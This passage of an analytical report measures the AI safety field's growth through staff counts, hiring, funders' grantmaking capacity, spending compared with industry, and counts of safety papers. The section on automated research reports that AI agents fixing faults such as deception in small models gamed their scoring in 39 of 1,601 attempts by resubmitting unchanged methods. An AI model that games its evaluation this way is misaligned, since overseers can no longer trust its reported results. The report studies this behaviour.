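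Closures are harder to count. The technical list records three, all in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute, a New York University group, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, although the last carried on as an advocacy group. That is 6% of the 49 listed groups that existed at the start of the year. The list records no closures in any other year, which is hard to believe in a field of small, young organisations. A group that opened in 2021 and closed in 2023 would be difficult to find with a web search in 2025.

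Mergers can look like closures. Timaeus, an interpretability group, started in 2023 with $143,000 from donors on Manifund's platform and later merged with Resolution, according to Manifund (2026). A simple count would record one group closing and another opening, although Timaeus's researchers may have kept working throughout.

The 66 active technical groups on McAleese's list are mostly tiny, with a median size of five FTE. The 38 groups with five or fewer FTE employ 21% of the staff. The five largest groups account for 181 of the 604 FTE, or 30%, and the ten largest for 48%. The five largest are the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, METR, Google DeepMind and Apart Research (at its corrected size of 30 FTE).

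Size matters because a group needs different people as it grows. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 31 people for its 2024 report *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. Groups with fewer than 10 FTE mainly wanted people who could run experiments, while those with 10 to 30 also prioritised managers and communicators. On McAleese's list, 43 of the 66 groups have fewer than 10 FTE. If many of them expand at once, they will all look for their first managers at about the same time.

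### Reserves, hiring and retention

The usual measure of financial security is:

months of reserves = money the organisation is free to spend / monthly expenditure

A group with $9 million in free reserves that spends $8 million a year has enough to cover 13.5 months. If it doubles its spending, the same reserves cover less than seven months, so a fall in this figure can mean growth as well as trouble. A rise can mean prudence, or that the group raised money and couldn't hire. There is no published series of this figure for the field. Researchers could build one from Form 990 filings, about two years late, if they excluded reserves that donors had restricted to particular projects.

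Job advertisements are a poor guide to unfilled posts. In September 2026 Coefficient said it was "hiring aggressively", yet by mid-October its careers page had no open roles, according to Manifund. It may have filled them all, or it may recruit by invitation. The number of applicants isn't a reliable guide either. In May, a Coefficient grantmaker reported in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that too few people had applied by the original deadline. Elsewhere in the field, general administrative jobs reportedly attract hundreds of applicants, but hardly any have the experience employers want.

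Better measures are the share of planned posts filled on time and the number of days from advertisement to first day at work. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) advertisement set a deadline of 20 October for a start in January 2027, a gap of 10 to 15 weeks, not counting the time the advertisement was open. At that speed, an organisation that wins a grant in the autumn will do little of its hiring that year.

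Staff departures increase the number of people an organisation must hire to grow. MATS wants to double its team and needs a process that fills more than 40 roles a year, according to its *Recruiting Lead* (2026). Some of those hires may replace people who leave. An organisation of 60 that wants to reach 120 but loses 15% of its original staff while growing needs 69 hires instead of 60.

Retention also differs between an organisation and the field, because someone who leaves one organisation may join another in the same field. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety work at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and by November Schmidt's website still listed no successor. His move reduced Schmidt's capacity but kept him in the field as a grantmaker. Researchers can measure both kinds of retention with archived team pages, by checking who left each page and whether they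 later appeared on another.

### Senior people and new entrants

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that technical organisations lack senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can supervise only so many people before quality suffers, so organisations can't expand quickly even when they have the money. Many respond by hiring only people who need little supervision, which leaves promising juniors with no way to enter the field. Some larger organisations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

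MATS describes this as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also trains researchers, so a shortage of them is a finding that suits it. The shortage of supervisors suits it less, because it suggests that more graduates won't help much on their own.

An April 2026 review of the field's talent constraints reaches similar conclusions, but it isn't independent confirmation. Its section on senior researchers relies on the same MATS interviews, and its section on grantmakers on posts by current and former Coefficient staff. Its claims about operations staff come partly from five unpublished interviews. The review acknowledges that it relies on a few sources, and it found almost no public data on hiring in governance.

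The same review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026. MATS alone plans at least three cohorts a year, each with more than 100 fellows and 50 mentors, according to its *Program Talent Manager* advertisement. MATS also reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety.

Those figures don't fit together well. If 80% of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows joined the field, it would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year. McAleese's total for 2025 was about 1,100, and growth of 40% would add only 440. Some people complete two or three fellowships and are counted each time. Others already work in the field, or take jobs at universities and companies that McAleese's list misses. MATS is also unusually selective, so its placement rate is probably higher than average. A useful retention figure would require following named individuals, counting each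 of them once, and checking where they were working two years later.

The number of mentors may limit growth more than the number of places. At MATS's ratio of two fellows per mentor, 2,000 fellows a year would need 1,000 mentor placements. Even if every mentor took on three cohorts a year, that would require more than 330 mentors, or over half of McAleese's technical total.

Recruiting experienced people from other fields would help, but moving into AI safety is hard. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and policy. They called the move the most complicated career change they had made. All of them had chosen to try, so the interviews can't show how many others never did.

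Introductory courses reach far more people, but their totals are easy to misread. BlueDot Impact lists 3,500 people trained in 2024 and over 10,000 in 2026. The second figure is probably a running total, because an undated BlueDot job advertisement, *Head of Operations*, apparently from late 2025, gives a total of over 6,000 since 2022. If so, BlueDot trained roughly 4,000 people in the year after the advertisement, not many more than in 2024.

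### Grantmakers as a limit

Funders need capacity too. Coefficient says staff time is the main thing stopping it from increasing its impact. Manifund estimates that 75 FTE at Coefficient work on AI safety. Of the 119 people who work on grants, it counted the 43 on AI-focused teams, then added a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff. The ratio of expected giving to staff, based on Manifund's staff estimates, varies widely between funders.

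| Funder | Expected giving in 2026, $ million | FTE on AI safety | $ million per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 75 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 3 | 83 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 200 | 18 | 11 |
| Macroscopic | 100 | 11 | 9 |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 | 12 | 8 |
| SFF | 64 | 10 | 6 |
| Lightcone Commons | 45 | 2 | 23 |
| AISTOF | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| All 13 funders in the bulletin | 1,852 | 140 | 13 |

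The extreme figures are poor measures of how hard anyone works. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess about its giving divided by the number of people it has publicly named, which is three. Lightcone Commons looks lean because the FTE column leaves out the 15 part-time evaluators who make its recommendations. The column also leaves out the 12 part-time recommenders SFF used in 2026.

The review of talent constraints repeats an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Coefficient's 43 people would account for most of them, so the estimate is either out of date or based on a stricter definition of grantmaker. Coefficient's $1 billion comes to about $23 million for each of its 43 people.

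A rising ratio can mean better use of time or less scrutiny. Coefficient is making larger grants, and most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. A $160 million grant doesn't take 160 times as long to investigate as a $1 million one. Coefficient has also cut steps. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute took 12 days from first conversation to approval. Judging whether the decisions are as good as before requires measuring what grantees achieve, which nobody can do yet.

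It is also unclear how many good grants funders miss. Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at what was then Open Philanthropy, wrote that hiring had held back its technical safety grants. But when his team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised at how few were excellent and ready to fund. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) argues that grantmakers can spend time finding founders, so having more grantmakers leads to more projects worth funding. If that is right, a shortage of good proposals is partly due to a shortage of grantmakers.

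Manifund uses part-timers to add grantmaking capacity without adding staff. In 2025 it gave 13 people budgets to make grants at their own discretion, and they gave away $2 million. At that rate, about $150,000 each, it would take thousands of people to give away $1 billion.

Delays are the most visible sign of strain. Schmidt Sciences planned to decide on two funding calls in summer 2026, but by 1 November it had announced no awards from either. The head of the company that runs SFF's process admitted to delays in 2026 and said that some recommended applications never went forward. Lightcone Commons expected recommendations around 23 October and had published none by 1 November, but one applicant had already announced a $275,000 grant. Publication dates can therefore overstate the wait, and a better measure is the number of days from application to decision, and then to payment. BlueDot reports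 an average of 12 days to a decision for its career grants and five for its small ones, but these grants are far smaller than Schmidt's, so the waiting times aren't directly comparable.

### Expansion at BlueDot and Epoch AI

BlueDot's chief executive wrote in October 2026 that the organisation had grown from 6 to 20 people in six months and would reach about 50 within a year. The chief executive had put the number at 15 in September, and the team list on BlueDot's website had 18 names on 1 November. Growth from 6 is therefore 2.5-fold, 3-fold or 3.3-fold, depending on the count.

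The starting point is just as uncertain. The *Head of Operations* advertisement says that BlueDot had recently doubled from 4 to 8 people and would pass 25 within 12 months. If BlueDot had 8 people in late 2025 and 6 the following spring, it shrank before it grew, and it has grown 2.5-fold in the better part of a year since the advertisement. This evidence is weak because the copy is on a third-party job board, but it shows why a growth claim needs both a start date and an end date.

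New staff are an expansion in any case, but whether they added capability depends on what BlueDot can now do. Part of its growth is the career grants it took over from Coefficient. Between 15 October and 1 November, BlueDot's totals rose by 113 grants worth $1.18 million, although nobody on its team page has a grants title. That is evidence of throughput, but evidence of capability would require checking whether recipients are more likely to be still working in the field a year later than similar applicants whom BlueDot turned down.

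Epoch AI plans to roughly triple its capacity, which could mean staff, projects or budget. It had 25 FTE in 2025 according to McAleese's two lists, so tripling its staff would mean about 75. Coefficient's yearly support is rising at least 2.7-fold. If staff triple and that support rises exactly 2.7-fold, support per FTE falls by 10%. If staff only double, support per FTE rises by 35%, which would suggest higher pay or more computing.

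Epoch's plans include both kinds of growth. More benchmarking and data work is expansion, and a simple test is whether Epoch covers more models without taking longer or making more mistakes. Its new programmes on the economics of AI would add capability if they let Epoch answer questions it couldn't take on before.

### AI systems as research labour

All these measures assume that people do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how far AI agents could do one kind of safety research themselves. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

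The agents tried to fix ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It could see the other agents' results but not the test questions. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

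share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. The scoring program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The best-scoring methods improved on the original model for all ten faults, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports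 that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the humans. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted one idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. The human participants also may not be the strongest in the field. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

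Even with those limits, headcount now leaves out some research input. A team of ten that runs agents day and night still counts as ten FTE. One agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

One full run is 240 agent-hours, which can be converted into human FTE in at least three ways.

| Method | Calculation | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
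| Time worked | One agent-hour equals one human hour | 240 |
| Results | 32 agent-hours match an eight-hour human idea | 60 |
| Cost | $960 of model fees at $150 an hour | 6.4 |

The answers differ by a factor of almost 40, and none is clearly right. Counting time assumes that an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's. The results method uses the average crossing point of 6.4 hours and assumes that all five agents worked throughout. It also has every weakness of the human comparison. The cost method leaves out the chips used for training, and its estimate of the agents' contribution would shrink whenever model fees fell, even if the agents did the same work.

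Any conversion would also apply to only one kind of task. These faults already had benchmarks, so a program could tell whether a fix worked. Much alignment research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on such tasks could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A thousand hours of that work might be worthless, or harmful if it gave people false confidence. Checking it takes up the time of senior researchers, who are already scarce. MATS's interviewees also found that experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad code.

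For now, automated labour belongs on its own line, with the agent-hours, the model, the cost and the number of results a person has checked. The accounts will usually include the cost already, under computing. A rise in computing per FTE used to mean that each researcher had more equipment, but it can now also mean that the organisation has bought research labour that staff counts leave out.

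## Comparing safety work with the growth of AI

Safety work can gain money, people and capacity every year and still fall behind AI as a whole. The relative growth formula can be used to check for this, but the result depends on which measure of AI growth is the denominator. In 2025 the revenue of the AI company Anthropic rose almost twelvefold, while its operating costs rose less than fourfold. A safety budget that doubled that year would have fallen behind both, but much further behind revenue.

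The safest rule is to compare money with money, people with people and papers with papers.

| Safety figure | Closest match | What a rising share would show |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly safety spending | Yearly spending on AI research | More of the research money goes to safety |
| Safety researchers (FTE) | All AI researchers (FTE) | More of the research workforce works on safety |
| Safety papers | All AI papers from the same journals or conferences | More of what researchers publish there is about safety |
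| Models tested | Models released | Testing covers more of what companies release |

Mixed ratios are hard to interpret. For example, the number of safety researchers per billion dollars of AI investment will fall if chips become more expensive, even if nobody leaves the field and no company builds anything new. None of the shares in the table measures risk. A rising share shows that people are putting relatively more effort into safety, but it doesn't show that AI is becoming safer.

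### Capital spending

The largest figure available for comparison is technology companies' spending on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to a Financial Times tally reported by Tom's Hardware. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are convenient to compare with this spending because the funder has given a 2025 total and a forecast for 2026.

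| | 2025 | 2026, planned | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI safety commitments | $0.351 billion | $1 billion | 185% |
| Capital spending by the four companies | $410 billion | $725 billion | 77% |
| Commitments as a share of capital spending | 0.09% | 0.14% | 61% |

If both plans hold, safety grants will grow more than twice as fast as capital spending but still equal only about a seventh of 1% of it. The gap in dollars will widen, because capital spending will rise by $485 for each extra dollar that Coefficient commits. Four more years at the same rates would take the grants to $66 billion a year and capital spending to about $7 trillion, and the share would still be below 1%. Neither rate can last that long, so the calculation only illustrates that a tiny share can stay small for years despite fast growth.

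Capital spending is also a poor comparison for grants that mostly pay researchers. A data centre lasts for years and serves millions of customers, few of whom do AI research, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. If the four companies stopped building in 2027, safety's share would rise sharply even if nobody hired another safety researcher.

Price changes also complicate the comparison, because researchers' pay and the price of computing can move in opposite directions. If the price of computing fell by 40% in 2026, the planned capital spending would buy 2.9 times as much computing as 2025's spending did. That is slightly more than the 2.8-fold growth in Coefficient's commitments, so the ranking in the table would reverse.

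Capital spending works better as a denominator for the computing that safety researchers use. Even then, adding it to AI developers' spending on computing would count much of the same computing twice, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft build data centres partly to fulfil contracts with those developers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for cloud computing over seven to ten years. Like multi-year grants, these commitments are hard to assign to particular years, and sources disagree about their size. Daily Sabah puts Anthropic's total at more than $500 billion over a decade, while the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at roughly $800 billion.

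### Revenue and research spending

Developers' spending on research is a closer match for safety grants. Private companies seldom publish it, but a company that sells shares to the public has to publish accounts, and these normally list research and development as a separate expense. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. Even the headline figures are enough to set an upper limit on its research spending:

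operating costs = revenue + operating loss

Anthropic had revenue of $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, with operating losses of $2.98 billion and $8.06 billion. Its operating costs were therefore about $3.37 billion and $12.65 billion. These costs include research, sales and serving customers.

| Denominator | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Coefficient's commitments relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
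| Anthropic's revenue | $0.39 billion | $4.59 billion | 1,089% | 44% in 2024, 7.6% in 2025 |
| Anthropic's operating costs | $3.37 billion | $12.65 billion | 276% | 5.0% in 2024, 2.8% in 2025 |

Coefficient's commitments grew 109% over the same year. Relative growth was therefore −82% against revenue and −44% against operating costs. The revenue figure is so low mainly because Anthropic had so few sales in 2024. A new company's revenue can grow tenfold from a small base, much faster than any established budget could be expected to grow.

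Revenue is still useful as a rough measure of how much people use AI, which matters if the risk comes from use rather than from research. By that measure, AI kept growing quickly in 2026. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of the year and, according to a Bloomberg figure that thezvi quotes, $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. But revenue also depends on prices. If a company halves its prices and its customers triple their use, revenue rises by only 50%.

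The loss in the formula has to be the operating loss. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, which *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* attributes largely to a rise in the value of bonds that convert into the company's shares. Adding the net loss to revenue would give costs of $97 billion for the six months, but operating costs were about $17 billion, and none of the difference was spent on research.

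A ratio based on Anthropic alone compares safety philanthropy with one very fast-growing company, not with the whole industry. A proper denominator would add up research spending at the same developers in both years, for the same reason that a matched sample of funders is better than a changing one. This would require more developers to publish accounts.

### Safety staff and company staff

Safety staffing can be measured as a share of a company's total staff or of its research staff. A hypothetical company grows from 1,000 employees to 3,000, while its researchers increase from 400 to 700 and its safety researchers from 40 to 70. Safety falls from 4% of all staff to 2.3% but remains 10% of research staff. Its share of all staff fell because the company hired many salespeople and support engineers, while its research priorities stayed the same.

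Total staff figures are much easier to find. A reader of McAleese's 2025 staff count quoted an estimate that OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in 2025. McAleese put OpenAI's technical safety staff at 20 in 2022 and 15 in 2025. If OpenAI grew at a steady percentage rate, it had about 530 employees in 2022, so the share working on technical safety fell from almost 4% to 0.5%.

Safety's share of staff is more likely to have fallen than risen, because total staff grew so fast. The figures above point to a sharp fall, but the safety counts are too rough to prove that the share fell or to show by how much. If there were 5 safety staff in 2022, the bottom of McAleese's range, and 45 in 2025, three times his count, the share would have risen from 0.9% to 1.5%.

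A newer staff total will improve this estimate only if there is a safety count from the same date. Anthropic's prospectus is the obvious source for a current total, because US rules call for companies going public to describe their workforce. Research staff are harder to count. CSET's count of AI developers could serve as a denominator for the whole industry if researchers identified safety staff from the same employee profiles.

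The same reader suggested that the wider AI field was growing by 30% to 40% a year, against 21% for technical safety staff. But the 21% is McAleese's fitted rate, which is biased downwards, and his lists are consistent with growth of anywhere from 21% to 45% a year between 2022 and 2025. Relative to the wider field, safety staff could therefore have shrunk by as much as 14% a year (21% growth against 40%) or grown by as much as 12% (45% against 30%). The reader's estimate for the wider field was also partly based on the number of machine-learning papers, which had roughly doubled every two years, so the comparison was partly between staff and papers.

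### Safety papers across all AI research

Growth in safety work is easier to compare with growth in AI using papers than using money or staff, because researchers have already counted safety papers and all AI papers from the same source. The best-known count, *Still a drop in the bucket* from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), found about 45,000 AI safety articles published between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number grew 312% over that period, or about 33% a year, but safety still made up only about 2% of all AI research.

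ETO deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, as research that tries to make AI systems do their jobs in real-world use with as little unintended harm as possible. This includes work on alignment, monitoring, robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and fairness. For example, a paper on why an image classifier fails in fog can qualify.

ETO's definition is broader than the middle scope on technical work but narrower on governance, so it doesn't fit neatly on the scope ladder. It excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, as well as research agendas and philosophical arguments about what fairness means. Public policy papers are less likely to qualify, even when they discuss AI safety.

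To apply the definition, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as relevant or not. They then wrote 83 simple rules, most of them based on keywords, venues or dates, and used the rules to produce rough labels for a larger set that included 15,000 other AI articles. Finally they trained a statistical model on the rough labels and ran it over the whole collection. ETO's *Documentation* gives two error rates for the model. Its precision is 73.1%, meaning that about 73 of every 100 articles it marks as safety really are. Its recall is 79.8%, meaning that it finds about 80 of every 100 real safety articles. Together they give a corrected total:

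true number = number marked × precision / recall

Correcting for both kinds of error reduces the count from 45,000 articles to about 41,000, so the errors nearly cancel out. The correction assumes that the rates measured on the test articles apply to the whole collection, but ETO drew some of those articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, where relevant papers are much more common. People also found the definition hard to apply. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the original label only 75% of the time.

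Constant error rates wouldn't affect measured growth, since they would scale every year's article count by the same factor. But some of ETO's rules use the year of publication. If those rules made the model more likely to label a recent article as safety than an older one with a similar abstract, part of the 312% would come from the rules. Checking a few hundred articles from 2018 and from 2023 by hand would show whether this happened.

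Safety's share of AI research has grown more than the 2% figure suggests. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, in an earlier edition covering 2017 to 2022, found that safety research grew 315% and also put its share at 2%. AI research more than doubled in the same period, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. If it had exactly doubled, safety's share would have roughly doubled too. A rise from 1.3% to 2.6% would fit both growth rates and average about 2%. The rise doesn't show in ETO's rounded figure because that figure pools all six years.

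ETO has since extended its data to 2024. The new pages give figures by country rather than a world total, but a total can be calculated from them. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles, so safety's share is about 3%.

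| Country | Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in all AI articles | Relative growth | Safety's share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 35% | 23% | 4.5% |
| China | 365% | 119% | 112% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 139% | 43% | 67% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 48% | 48% | 3.2% |
| India | 1,481% | 212% | 407% | 1.2% |

Safety grew faster than AI research in all five countries. India's very high growth was from a small base, and its share is still the lowest in the table.

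The editions can't be joined into one series. Comparing 45,000 articles with 56,000 suggests growth of 24%, but the two periods share five of their six years, so most of the articles are in both totals. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that between editions ETO also dropped the Web of Science database, which removed about 7% of publications, and reworked the data on authors' institutions. ETO found that the loss was fairly even across fields and regions, so it should affect shares less than totals. The American share of safety articles, however, fell from 40% to 30% to 21% over the three editions. American output was growing throughout the latest period, so the revised data on institutions may explain much of that fall.

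Growth in safety research also looks weaker when compared with growth in research on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, instead of all AI research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that language model research grew 886% between 2019 and 2024. Among the ten countries that publish the most safety research, only India's safety output grew faster. Anyone who thinks the danger lies mainly in language models could fairly conclude that safety research fell behind, even though its share of all AI research rose.

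### Safety papers at the leading conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their most important work at three yearly conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026 a small project with a grant from BlueDot classified all 55,794 papers accepted by these conferences since 2019. It found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2%.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
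| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share of papers about safety at the three conferences rose 25-fold from 2019 to 2026. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, but this probably doesn't distort it much because the three conferences have similar safety shares. The 2019 figure is a bigger concern because it rests on only nine safety papers. Four more that year would cut the increase to 17-fold. Measured from 2020, the increase is 12-fold.

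This project used a narrower definition than ETO. A DeepSeek language model classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety (misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general work on AI's abilities. Much of what ETO counts as safety would fall into the second or third class. The largest topics within the safety class were interpretability (657 papers) and alignment training (457).

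The project's error check was also weaker than ETO's. The team revised the instructions until the results seemed fair, and published the model's reasoning for every paper so that anyone could dispute it. In their summary, they give no precision or recall and acknowledge that the boundaries between the classes are fuzzy.

Another count, in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), helps show how far to trust this result. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the same three. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, a 13-fold increase. When a model from a different developer repeated part of the work, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics in 98% of cases. Agreement on whether the topic was central to the paper was lower, at 85%, with a kappa of 0.46. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect, so 0.46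 is only moderate. A human reader agreed with the main model in 29 of the 34 cases where the two models differed on this point.

Silva's result supports the upward trend but doesn't independently support the definition. Both projects used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes, so they would tend to make the same mistakes on borderline cases.

Counts of safety papers depend heavily on where a study draws the line between safety and other fields. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller matched papers against 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check each match. They counted robustness and verification as safety. Of the papers they classed as safety, 1,882 were also in Silva's collection. Her first screening classed only 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine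 learning and the rest as ethics.

Growth in safety papers also needn't come from the organisations that safety funders support. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. By 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text were, or 16%. By the BlueDot-backed project's own estimate, it missed about a tenth of such links, which would barely change that share. The number of supported papers rose 30-fold, but most of the new papers came from researchers outside the dedicated field. Staff counts based on lists of safety organisations miss these researchers, which helps explain how the number of papers can grow so much faster than the number of staff.

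### How both counts can be right

One count shows a share that stayed near 2%, while the other shows a 25-fold rise. Most of this discrepancy disappears when both counts cover the same years.

| | ETO | Conference count |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | English-language AI research worldwide | Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS |
| Scope | Includes fairness, explainability and general robustness | Misalignment and risks from advanced systems |
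| Classifier | Statistical model trained on rough labels | Language model with written instructions |
| Error check | 73% precision, 80% recall | Published reasoning, no error rate |
| Headline period | 2018 to 2023 | 2019 to 2026 |
| Share for 2019 to 2024 | About 3% | 1.9% |

The last row pools each source's figures over the same six years, and ETO's share is higher. In 2023, when ETO's headline figures end, safety made up only 1.5% of conference papers. That share had risen 4.6-fold since 2019, and it rose another 5.5-fold in the next three years. ETO's older edition ends just before the steepest part of the rise, and its newer edition covers only the first year of it.

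Scope explains much of the remaining difference in growth. Silva also counted ethics papers, which rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 but stayed between 5% and 7% of all papers. The combined share of safety and ethics papers rose from 5.1% to 12.4%, a 2.4-fold increase, compared with 13-fold for safety alone using the same papers and classifier. A broad count already includes a lot of established research, so rapid growth in one new topic has a smaller proportional effect on the total.

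The conferences are also too small to have much effect on ETO's figures. They accepted about 32,000 papers between 2019 and 2024, fewer than 2% of the AI articles in ETO's collection. Their 585 safety papers would make up about 1% of ETO's safety total. ETO's denominator also includes a lot of applied work, and AI in medicine alone accounts for roughly 10% of it. Researchers who use an existing model to read X-rays have little reason to write about misalignment, so a surge of interest in it among those who build the models may barely change those figures.

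The conference count is the better source on whether leading machine-learning researchers have taken up safety, and they clearly have. ETO is better for estimating how much of the world's AI research deals with whether systems work as intended. Neither is much help in measuring company research that never appears in public. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) comes closer, because it compares safety and reliability papers with all generative-AI research at selected companies and universities, and includes research posts on the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. It still uses publication as a proxy for effort, so a company that became more secretive about its products than about its safety research would appear to care more about safety.

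### Is a share the right test?

People who want safety to keep pace with AI argue that risk grows with AI activity, because more models need more tests and more customers create more chances for misuse. They also worry that AI can speed up its own development. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that using AI in its research could make its models advance faster than its ability to develop and check safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Companies list a wide range of possible risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that this is already happening.

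Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed the best-known share target in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least one third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Anthropic's accounts show $12.65 billion in operating costs for 2025. If half of that was research, one third of the research budget would be $2.1 billion. Even at $198 million per 100 FTE, the highest cost used earlier for company staff, that would pay for more than 1,000 safety researchers, compared with the 40 McAleese counted at Anthropic that year.

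A target like this is simple enough for outsiders to check if companies publish their research budgets and say what they count, but both conditions are demanding. "Safety and ethical use" is close to the broad scope, so a company could get much nearer to a third by reclassifying the routine training that makes its chatbot polite. It could also reach the target by cutting other research, which some of the target's supporters might welcome. To stay at the target, it would then have to increase safety spending as fast as the rest of its research budget every year, even if there were too few experienced people to supervise the work.

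The opposing view is that a problem may need a certain amount of work, however much the industry spends. If researchers find a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems, every developer can use it, and doubling a company's spending on data centres doesn't make the method twice as hard to find. McAleese took roughly this position when a reader compared the safety field with the hundreds of thousands of people in green jobs. He replied that the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people while discovering the law of gravitation took one, and that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. His figures for past projects came from ChatGPT, so they are illustrations at best. The reader answered that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

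The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose, as an invented example, that a problem needs 10,000 researcher-years of work, and the safety field starts with 1,100 people and grows 40% a year. After five years, the field will have done about 12,000 researcher-years of work, which is enough. But if the AI workforce grows 60% a year over the same period, safety's share of it falls each year and is 41% lower in the fifth year than in the first, so the field fails the share test.

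But the growth of AI matters even if the amount of safety work needed is fixed, because it can shorten the time available to do it. If dangerous systems arrive after three years instead of five, the same field will have done only about 4,800 researcher-years of work, less than half of what is needed. The right comparison is then between the work remaining and the time left. Nobody can measure either with much confidence, which is one practical reason people use shares instead.

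Much of the disagreement would shrink if people stopped using a single share to measure every kind of safety work. The share of new models that are thoroughly tested is a sensible measure of testing, while the total work done so far is a better measure of reusable research. Governance falls between the two, since one law can cover a whole industry but inspectors have to visit each company.

A rising share can also hide neglect of particular problems. In Silva's count, interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of safety papers. Work on controlling untrustworthy systems, scheming, dangerous abilities and biological risks accounted for 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%. The BlueDot-backed count, which runs a year later, found 101 such papers out of 2,328, or 4.3%. Silva focuses on a different omission, arguing that the prevailing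 definition of safety excludes racial harm. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts names Black communities, and only 11% mention harm to any people or social group, a proportion that hardly changed while the field grew more than thirtyfold.

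## A worked estimate and its margin of error

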